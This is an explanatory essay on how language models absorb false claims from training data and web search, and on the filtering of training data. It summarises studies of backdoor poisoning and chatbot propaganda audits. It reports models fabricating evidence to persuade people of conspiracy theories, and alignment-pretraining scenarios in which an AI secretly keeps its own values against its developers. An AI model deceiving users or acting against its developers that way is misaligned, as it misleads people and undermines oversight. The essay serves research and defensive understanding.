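A chatbot can pick up a false claim from the web during training or while searching the web to prepare an answer. It could pick up the myth that we use only a tenth of our brains either way, but it could find a rumor that began this morning only by searching. Developers usually have to train a model further to change what it has learned, whereas a new article debunking a rumor can change a searching chatbot's answer within days.

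### False claims in the training data

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarizes a 2025 study in which Alber and colleagues added false medical text amounting to 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8% on prompts designed to provoke them. Scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same, so a developer who ran only those benchmarks would have missed the change.

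False text that makes up only 0.001% of a corpus can be a large share of the text on one subject. Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens contains 10 million accurate tokens about a drug. If another 0.001% of the corpus, or 1 million tokens, is false text about that drug, one in eleven tokens about the drug is false. The experiment is therefore better evidence about falsehoods concentrated on one subject than about the scattered mistakes in ordinary web text.

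Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, giving the larger models more text. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed roughly constant as the corpus grew, so adding clean text evidently does little to dilute a backdoor.

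A larger corpus probably dilutes an ordinary false claim more than it dilutes a backdoor. If a backdoor's trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, the model never learns a different response to it from clean text. But accurate text about vaccines contradicts a false claim about them, and a larger corpus contains more of that text. In Krestnikov's controlled training, models generally favored the more frequent of two consistent systems. False claims about obscure subjects may behave more like backdoors, because so little other text mentions those subjects, but Souly and colleagues didn't test this.

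Governments already influence training data on a large scale. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies of this. Models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom, and training datasets contained text scripted by the Chinese state. When the researchers trained an open model further, scripted text made it more favorable to China's leaders and institutions than other state media did, and ordinary Chinese text had the least effect, according to CSMaP, a New York University research center.

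An answer can have a favorable tone without making a false claim, and the audits date from 2023 and 2024. One of the researchers, writing as solomonmg, has since found that newer models complete state media phrases from memory much more often than the older models did. Completing a slogan doesn't mean a model endorses it, but it does show that models still learn from this material.

### Chatbots and current propaganda

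Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes a test of six of them by the American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as whether the event happened, and a leading question that assumed it had. In mid-July, they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

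NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it opened with an accurate reply or a challenge to the false premise, analyzed the claim or its sources correctly, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. For example, when Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

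Other answers were partly right. Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI did warn that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer, and NPR did not count the answer as a debunk.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if nothing in its answer challenged the story, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links, although overall they debunked most of the stories. Google's summaries usually debunked them, but Bing's usually did not. Google objected that such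 questions are rare in normal use and that many of the failed answers gave useful context.

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, argue that earlier audits used too few questions, chose them in ways outsiders couldn't check, and neglected the variation in a model's answers. Their own system writes questions automatically, some from documented Kremlin propaganda and others from news reports about Ukraine. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), they report putting 6,000 questions to five leading models and collecting nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. Fewer than 10% of answers to the questions drawn from propaganda agreed with the Kremlin's narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When models presented the Kremlin's view of events, they questioned it more than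 half the time.

The British think tank Demos got less reassuring results with more lurid claims, Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Euronews). Its researchers took 50 claims from a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner paramilitary force, and asked five models about them in English, German and French. About 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way, while 16.6% endorsed them or treated them as legitimate debate. GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the group's articles as evidence that processed human meat was going to Ukrainian warehouses. The other 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the EU and the US have sanctioned the group.

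Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, began asking models in February 2026 about claims it was about to debunk. In five months it recorded 39 major errors by Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini. It doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the errors don't give a failure rate, but they do show that models struggle with pictures and videos. Of the 33 errors made before Full Fact published its article on the claim, 27 involved one or the other. Several models accepted a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair flight, and one labeled real footage of a market fire AI-generated.

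### Why the audits disagree

The audits disagree partly because they define failure differently. An answer that reports both sides of a dispute without reaching a conclusion fails NPR's test for debunking, but it may not count as agreeing with the Kremlin's narrative under Greene and Shapiro's definition. So a failure rate of about 25% in one audit and under 10% in the other could describe similar behavior. NewsGuard's audit of Chinese chatbots also counts refusals as failures. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason is that the Chinese chatbots often decline to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, which leaves the user uninformed but doesn't repeat the falsehood.

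The American think tank FDD (2026) counted only citations of state-aligned media, because it saw no universal standard for judging bias. Such counts don't measure how often chatbots repeat false claims, since a chatbot may cite a propaganda site to refute it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots in April 2025 on claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked sites. Of 34 answers that cited the network, only four used it to support a false claim.

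The wording and subject of the questions matter too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), another think tank, found that chatbots cited Russian sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to openly manipulative ones, The Insider reports. ISD also found that questions about peace talks produced twice as many citations of state-attributed sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees. An audit of the same chatbot can therefore produce a high or low figure depending on the questions used.

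NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers. A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found support for such claims in only 21 of 416 answers, or 5%. The researchers used some of NewsGuard's questions but added others about well-known falsehoods that the press had already debunked. The chatbots cited the network almost only when asked narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The researchers attribute this to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages, rather than to Russia having succeeded in planting claims in the models' training data.

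Data voids also help explain why models struggle with recent claims. Full Fact questioned the models just before publishing its articles, when there was often no correction to find. After the articles appeared, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair photograph got it right, and some cited Full Fact when correcting other errors. However, two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, and Grok dropped one false statement about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was mayor.

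Full Fact also reached the models through the developers' interface and gave them links to social media posts instead of the images, as OpenAI pointed out, so some models may never have received the images. Google complained that the Gemini versions were out of date and said its website debunked the same claims when it checked later. By then, though, the website could probably draw on Full Fact's published corrections, which made the test easier.

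Searching exposes a model to bad sources as well as good ones. In NPR's test, state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Those sites may have misled it, but a lack of independent coverage would also lead to both more citations of such sites and more failures. In a clearer example from NewsGuard, Copilot was asked how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president, and it repeated a false figure from a site in a network of fake news outlets. When asked about the petition in NPR's test, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. In earlier experiments, models rarely weighed a site's reliability unless they were first asked to rate it.

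Small samples add uncertainty of their own. The Policy Genome study that Euronews (2026) covered asked only seven questions. For an observed rate $p$ and $n$ independent answers, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In NPR's test, six chatbots gave 180 answers about 15 stories, and about 75% of the answers debunked the false claim. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points. But all six chatbots may fail on a story with no published correction. If the answers about each story always succeeded or failed together, $n$ would be 15 and the standard error about 11 points. The true standard error lies between these two figures. Repeating a question doesn't make the answers independent, so the 416 answers from April 2025, which came from 13 questions, give a less precise estimate than 416 independent answers would.

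### Arguing for a falsehood on request

A model that can recognize a falsehood may still argue for it if someone asks. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a model. The researchers had told the model to argue for or against the theory. An automatic fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

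| Model | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
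| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, the models could raise belief in the theories about as well as they could lower it. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made no detectable difference. But arguments against the theories produced more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points away from their theory, and 7% moved that far towards it.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success in promoting the theories by about two-thirds and left its success in debunking them largely intact. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't try to, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out accurate facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive. The instruction could work only because GPT-4o could already tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones fairly well, but it didn't use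 this ability without the instruction.

The model instructed to be accurate still raised belief by 4.6 points, probably by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. Claude's rate of false claims was about half that of Gemini or Grok, but Claude raised belief at least as much. A filter that checks each sentence separately would miss deception that relies on selecting and omitting facts.

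GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the other models, although its instructions also allowed it to invent evidence. When told to promote the theories, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Participants' belief fell by 14.0 points, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. A capable model can therefore resist in this way, but whether it does evidently depends on how the developer trains it.

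The effects on belief were also reversible. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the model's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But all the participants began undecided, so the experiments don't show how firm believers or skeptics would respond.

### Which weaknesses have faded

Several of these audits used models that developers had already replaced, which is common in the field. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the evaluation appeared. Current models may therefore no longer have the weaknesses that an evaluation reports.

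In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) measured how quickly this happens. They retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models, released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each effect's size by model release date. They called a finding expired if its fitted effect was a fifth or less of the original by the end of September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

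Most of the findings that no longer hold for current models were about failures of ability. In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews didn't exist, but recent models given the same prompts rarely invent a citation. Newer models also rarely abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it.

Other weaknesses that affect web search have shrunk but not disappeared. Models still make things up about niche subjects, where data voids are most likely, and they remain somewhat vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text they read contains instructions meant to hijack them. The findings that persisted or strengthened mostly concern preferences and judgment. The tendency to praise whatever the user prefers was one of the three effects that grew stronger.

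An expired finding can still hold for individual models, since Queen and Zou classify the overall trend. They also chose widely cited findings, which developers are most likely to know about and fix, so less famous weaknesses may last longer. Mistakes about breaking news may be among these lasting weaknesses, because even a much better model can't cite a correction that nobody has published, though it can report that it found no reliable evidence either way.

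## Should harmful or low-quality text be removed before training?

Developers can stop a model from learning some things by deleting some text before training. They delete spam and garbled pages because training on them wastes computing time. Many also delete technical text that could help someone cause harm, and abusive text so that the model doesn't learn to be abusive. Deletion works much better for some of these purposes than for others.

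### Who decides what is useful

The open model Olmo 3 has one of the best-documented filters. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules removed 84.6% of them, including pages from spam and adult sites, very short or very repetitive pages, and pages not in English. Deleting duplicates cut the remaining 38.8 billion to 9.7 billion. The final training mix contained 3.15 billion documents, about 1.2% of the original number. Many of the deleted documents were copies, so the filter kept a larger share of the distinct text.

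The researchers also trained a quality classifier, a small program that scores documents, to distinguish examples of good text from ordinary web pages. A document scores well if it resembles the good examples, which were mostly instructions with answers, conversations with AI assistants, and answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. *DataComp-LM* (2024), whose method they largely followed, used the top-voted answer to each forum post, so the forum's users helped define quality.

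Another way to define quality is to have a large language model grade documents. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the company Reflection. Reflection's engineers wrote a prompt describing what makes text good, had a large model label several hundred thousand documents, and trained a small classifier on the labels. They then used the classifier to filter the English web text that had survived earlier cleaning, and kept 45% of it.

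Benchmarks provide another standard for selecting text. To decide how much text to include on each topic, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them, and chose the mixture with the best predicted average result. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) describes "quality" in this field as a classifier's prediction of how useful a document will be for pretraining, which is only a proxy for benchmark scores.

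Quality classifiers often disagree. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared a classifier for educational text with one for informative text and found that their top 1,000 web domains had only 368 in common. Reflection's engineers tested two widely used classifiers on a small set of difficult documents that people had sorted into good and bad. Given one good and one bad document, one classifier scored the good document higher 65% of the time and the other 52%, where guessing would give 50%. Reflection's own classifier did so 91% of the time, but the same team had defined good text for it and built the test.

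Even simple filtering rules can discard valuable text. Reflection's engineers calculated that a standard set of rules, designed for ordinary prose, would have deleted 80% to 88% of the mathematical, scientific and programming pages they kept. What a model learns about usefulness from filtered text therefore depends partly on the people who chose the examples, wrote the grading prompt and picked the benchmarks.

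### Junk mostly wastes computing time

Low-quality text may do little lasting damage. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* trained models on a random sample of 670 million tokens from the web and on five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained on the unfiltered sample, given enough passes through the data. The test was how well the models predicted three collections of cleaner text, so the result doesn't just reflect an ability to predict junk.

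Deliberately ruined text also did little harm. Adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, except in the version with the most shuffled text, whose training stopped before it caught up. The researchers suggest that shuffled text can help because it still puts related words near each other, such as "France" and "Paris" in a sentence about the capital of France. They also think a large network can process junk separately from good text, while a small one has to use the same capacity for both.

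Filtering makes sense at present. The researchers estimate that training on the full 240-trillion-token crawl would beat training on one standard filtered version only with about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. Reflection's smaller experiments also support filtering. Its engineers divided their text into twenty quality levels. The smallest models did best when trained on the top three levels, and the largest they tested did best on the top six.

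The researchers acknowledge that false statements are different from gibberish. A fluent page that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France looks like any other page, and enough such pages would teach a model the wrong capital. The researchers argue that such text is rare. They had GPT-5 mini examine web documents that shared keywords with exam questions in four subjects, and found at least ten times as many documents that supported the correct answer as contradicted it. However, exam questions on astronomy or medical genetics rarely concern popular misconceptions, which are the errors a model is most likely to pick up from the web.

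### Learning from toxic text

Abusive text presents a different problem, because a model may need to recognize abuse to avoid it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text from which they had removed varying amounts of toxic material. They identified this material with Perspective API, an automatic classifier for insults, threats and obscenity. Stricter filtering made the models write less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognizing toxicity, even after fine-tuning on that task. Removing the least toxic documents instead produced the models that recognized toxicity best.

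Longpre and colleagues found that books scored high on both toxicity and quality, and that filtering out low-quality text made the models' output more toxic. They stress that the scores come from classifiers and may not match a human reader's judgment.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic text could make a model easier to correct later. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some features must share directions in its activation space. If $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, scaled to length 1, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

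$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

If the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with the direction for informal speech, pushing the activations away from toxicity will also make the model's writing more formal. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, the direction for a feature that was rare in the training data overlapped with other features' directions more than theirs did with one another. This overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of the rare feature.

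They then trained versions of Olmo with 1 billion parameters, each on the same amount of clean web text plus between 0% and 25% from the message board 4chan. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with the most 4chan text than in the one with none. More importantly, the model with the most 4chan text had more components that separated toxic from harmless text very well.

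This made toxicity easier to remove by steering, which shifts the model's activations away from the toxicity direction as it writes. The table compares a model trained only on clean text with one trained on 10% toxic text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher loss on ordinary web text means steering has done more damage to the model's general ability.

| Steering | Clean text: toxicity | Clean text: loss | 10% toxic text: toxicity | 10% toxic text: loss |
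|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With weak steering, that model was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and the steering damaged it much less. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where the 4chan model with medium steering had similar toxicity and loss to the clean model with strong steering. Once the share of toxic text exceeded 10%, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

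The toxic text helped little when the model was fine-tuned on good examples, lowering toxicity from 39.3 to 37.6. It helped more with a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, lowering toxicity from 38.9 to 27.5. As an alternative to removal, the researchers also tried writing a toxicity label beside each sentence, much like the domain markers discussed earlier. The labels helped, but gave a worse balance of toxicity and loss than 10% toxic text with weak steering.

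These models were small, and all the added toxic text came from one forum, so the best share of toxic text for a large model could be quite different. A model could also recognize abuse without understanding why it is wrong. That understanding depends on how the model represents morality.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Deletion has worked much better against specialized knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some models. Their filter searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from relevant papers. In the strictest version, they deleted every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, they used a classifier in the last stage of pretraining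 to restore the documents it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

The researchers tested the models on public questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered text did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

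Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues also tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as defenses added in post-training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled one of those post-training defenses but didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. The researchers point out that 300 million tokens is still not very much. A determined attacker could train for longer, though collecting suitable text might be expensive.

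Filtering seems to become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual medical tokens, so an article about farming could lose a passage about food poisoning and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they deleted whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

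In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training steps that deliberately made a model worse at predicting medical text. Restoring a 1-billion-parameter model to the level of an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

However, a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. A post-training defense that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and the abstract in the prompt. A search tool could also supply the missing information.

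Some capabilities are also hard to separate from ordinary skills. Breaking into a computer system draws on general knowledge of programming and networks, so a model trained without text about cyberattacks would probably still have some of that ability.

### The same text can help or harm

A detailed description of a flaw in widely used software shows administrators which machines to repair and intruders which machines to attack. Such text is dual-use, meaning that it serves both good and harmful purposes, and a classifier can't determine from the description alone who will use it or why. Deleting it protects some people from intruders but deprives administrators of help.

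Filters also delete text that merely resembles dangerous material. In the last stage of pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*, filtering by a list of terms alone would have removed 9.4% of the documents, but adding a classifier reduced this to 5.0%. The classifier therefore labeled nearly half of the flagged documents harmless.

A filtered model can still use text in its prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that controls access to its model could leave dual-use knowledge out of training and provide it to trusted users through a database. Access would then depend on who is asking as well as on what the text contains. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model, since anyone can run one with any text they like.

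A filter can also miss harm that isn't visible in the text. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Adding examples of good behavior

Developers can also try to influence a model by adding text. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model told that it is an AI assistant might imitate them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One received ordinary web text, and another received web text without most discussion of AI. The other two received ordinary web text plus generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

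The researchers then gave the models two sets of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly preserve the AI's own values. The generated documents covered situations like those in one set but not the other. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action, which here means the one that goes against what the developers want.

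| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The model also improved on new situations, which shows that it hadn't just memorized the answers. After the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the examples only in the last 1% of base-model training.

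Training on the good examples lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points. It also did not prevent emergent misalignment after narrow training on harmful examples. The tests asked models to choose between two written options, which measures what a model predicts an AI assistant would do. This may differ from what the model does when it has tools and a long task. Tice and colleagues chose simple tests because their models were too weak for more realistic ones.

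### Preventing a capability or a tendency

O'Brien and colleagues propose that their filtering succeeded where toxicity filters disappointed because it targeted a capability rather than a tendency. A capability such as answering specialized questions about biology depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. If a developer deletes those documents, a model cannot easily recover the facts. A tendency such as insulting people needs no special knowledge, because insults consist mostly of ordinary words. Deleting abusive text therefore leaves the model able to produce abuse, while removing examples that would help it recognize abuse.

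An experiment by Rathi and Radford supports this distinction. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar material. In line with this, filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar.

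How a developer filters also matters, because models trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Deletion can sometimes weaken a tendency, and in the experiment by Tice and colleagues it reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Their results still fit the idea that bad examples can be useful in context. Many of the documents that worked best described an AI considering a harmful action and explained why it chose not to take it. The model trained on stories of badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, much as some toxic text made toxicity easier to remove.

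Popular misconceptions don't fit either category well. The claim that people use only a tenth of their brains is a specific piece of information, like a fact about biology, but it appears in many documents, including those that refute it. Deleting every document that mentions it would leave a model unable to explain what is wrong with it. A filter that deleted only the documents that endorse it would have to distinguish endorsing a claim from reporting it, and someone would have to identify the claim as false.

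## What could ground the difference between true and false for a machine that only reads?

A person can check the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains by looking at brain scans, but a model in pretraining can only compare it with other text, including what people have written about brain scans. Whether that is enough to separate true claims from false ones depends partly on what makes a claim true, and philosophers have three main theories about this.

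### Correspondence, coherence and success

According to the correspondence theory, a claim is true if the world is the way the claim describes it. Aristotle gave an early version in the *Metaphysics*. A model that only reads can't compare a sentence with what it describes, so it has no direct evidence that the sentence is true in this sense. Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) argue in *Truth machines* that a language model may often produce true statements but has no procedure for verifying them. They say a model trained only on European texts from before 1500 would always put the Earth at the center of the universe. That may be too strong, since Copernicus relied heavily on ancient observations that had survived in books. The correspondence theory defines truth but doesn't provide a test for it, and a reader can repeat a true claim without being able to check it.

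On the coherence theory, which Harold Joachim defended in *The Nature of Truth* (1906), a claim is true if it belongs to a body of judgments that fit together. Text offers plenty of evidence about which claims fit together. But Bertrand Russell objected in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) that a novelist could invent a past that fits everything we know but never happened. Munn and colleagues find a modern counterpart in training data, which includes posts from online communities that have their own internally coherent "truths". Krestnikov's small networks also showed no general preference for correct mathematics over a coherent false system.

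Pragmatists connect truth with success. William James argued in *Pragmatism* (1907) that true ideas are those we can verify and that guide us well in practice. Text contains many reports of success and failure, such as repair logs and accident inquiries. In pretraining, however, the model succeeds only by predicting the next token, and learning a false claim that everyone repeats helps it do that. Its success would be evidence of truth only if it also depended on whether the engine ran or the bridge held, rather than just on what people wrote about them.

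### Two explanations that fit equally well

A learner could set these theories aside and try to work out which sources are reliable. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for doing this when nobody knows the right answers. They wanted to establish facts about patients from clinicians' conflicting records. Their model gives each source an unknown accuracy $p$, the probability that it answers correctly. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, the key assumption is that sources make mistakes independently.

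Suppose three websites, A, B and C, answer many yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is the right answer half the time. A and B usually agree, and C usually contradicts them. A and B may be right 90% of the time and C only 10%, or A and B may be right 10% of the time and C 90%. In both cases, A and B agree on 82% of the questions, and A and C disagree on 82%.

Let $x_i$ be 1 if source $i$ answers yes and 0 if it answers no. The probability of a set of answers is

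$$P(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\prod_i p_i^{x_i}(1-p_i)^{1-x_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\prod_i (1-p_i)^{x_i}p_i^{1-x_i}$$

The first product is the probability of those answers if the claim is true, and the second is their probability if it is false. Replacing every $p$ with $1-p$ only swaps the two products, so the total stays the same. The table shows this for a claim that A and B affirm and C denies.

| Accuracies of A, B and C | Probability of these answers if the claim is true | If the claim is false | Average |
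|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.729 | 0.001 | 0.365 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.729 | 0.365 |

More answers from these websites wouldn't help, because any set of answers is as probable under one explanation as under the other. The training loss depends only on the probability of the text, so it is the same for both explanations.

Agreement does reveal how informative each source is. In *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016), Bonald and Combes define a source's reliability as $\theta = 2p - 1$, which is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. If yes counts as 1 and no as −1, the average product of two sources' answers, $C_{ij}$, equals $\theta_i\theta_j$. For the three websites, this gives

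$$\theta_A^2 = \frac{C_{AB}\,C_{AC}}{C_{BC}} = \frac{0.64 \times (-0.64)}{-0.64} = 0.64$$

The reliability of A is therefore either 0.8 or −0.8, and we can't tell which from the answers. Narrowing it to these two values requires three informative sources, because two give only the product of their reliabilities.

### What could break the tie

An anchor, a claim independently established as true or false, can decide between the two explanations. Suppose the learner knows that a claim is true, and that A and B affirmed it while C denied it. These answers have a probability of 0.729 if A and B are the reliable sources and 0.001 if C is, so this anchor favors A and B by 729 to 1. An anchor that A got right and both B and C got wrong would favor the same explanation by only 9 to 1.

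These odds assume that A, B and C answer independently. If B copies A's answers and C automatically contradicts A, the anchor tests only A, and the odds are only 9 to 1, not 729 to 1. An anchor on one subject may also be useless on another. An astrology website may be right about Jupiter's position every night, but checking those positions wouldn't show whether Librans are indecisive.

A system that can act in the world can produce its own anchors, for example by running a program to see whether it works. Knowing how often the right answer is "yes" could also break the tie, but the learner would have to learn this from something other than the pattern of agreement.

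Without any of these, the learner must assume in advance that sources are right more often than wrong. Bonald and Combes (2016) explain in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* that their method must assume sources say "mostly the truth", because nothing else in their model distinguishes true answers from false ones. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) makes a similar assumption by starting its calculations as if most annotators were consistent. With this starting point, the model fitted unseen data better than with the best of 30 random ones.

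For the three websites, the assumption favors A and B, because the three reliabilities add up to 0.8 if A and B are the reliable ones and −0.8 if C is. But if A and B were repeating a popular myth that C was debunking, the assumption would favor the myth just as strongly.

### Why expect people to be right?

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that we trust witnesses because experience has shown us that their reports usually match the facts. A model that only reads lacks this basis for trust because it can compare reports only with other reports, not with the facts.

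Thomas Reid thought that trust comes before experience. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he argued that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that even great liars tell the truth far more often than they lie. This would supply the prior assumption the learner needs. But Reid's argument is about sincerity, and people can sincerely say false things, as most people do when they say that we use only a tenth of our brains.

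Donald Davidson also argued in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) that to work out what speakers of an unknown language mean, we have to assume that most of what they say is true. If they regularly used a phrase on dry days, we would translate it as "it's dry" rather than conclude that they were always wrong about rain. So people could hardly be wrong about everyday things most of the time, because their words would then mean something else. They can still be wrong about neuroscience, because the word "brain" gets its meaning mostly from uses outside neuroscience.

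If sources do tend to be right, combining them can help a great deal. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that when voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11 and about 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows, and with 101 voters it is right about 2% of the time.

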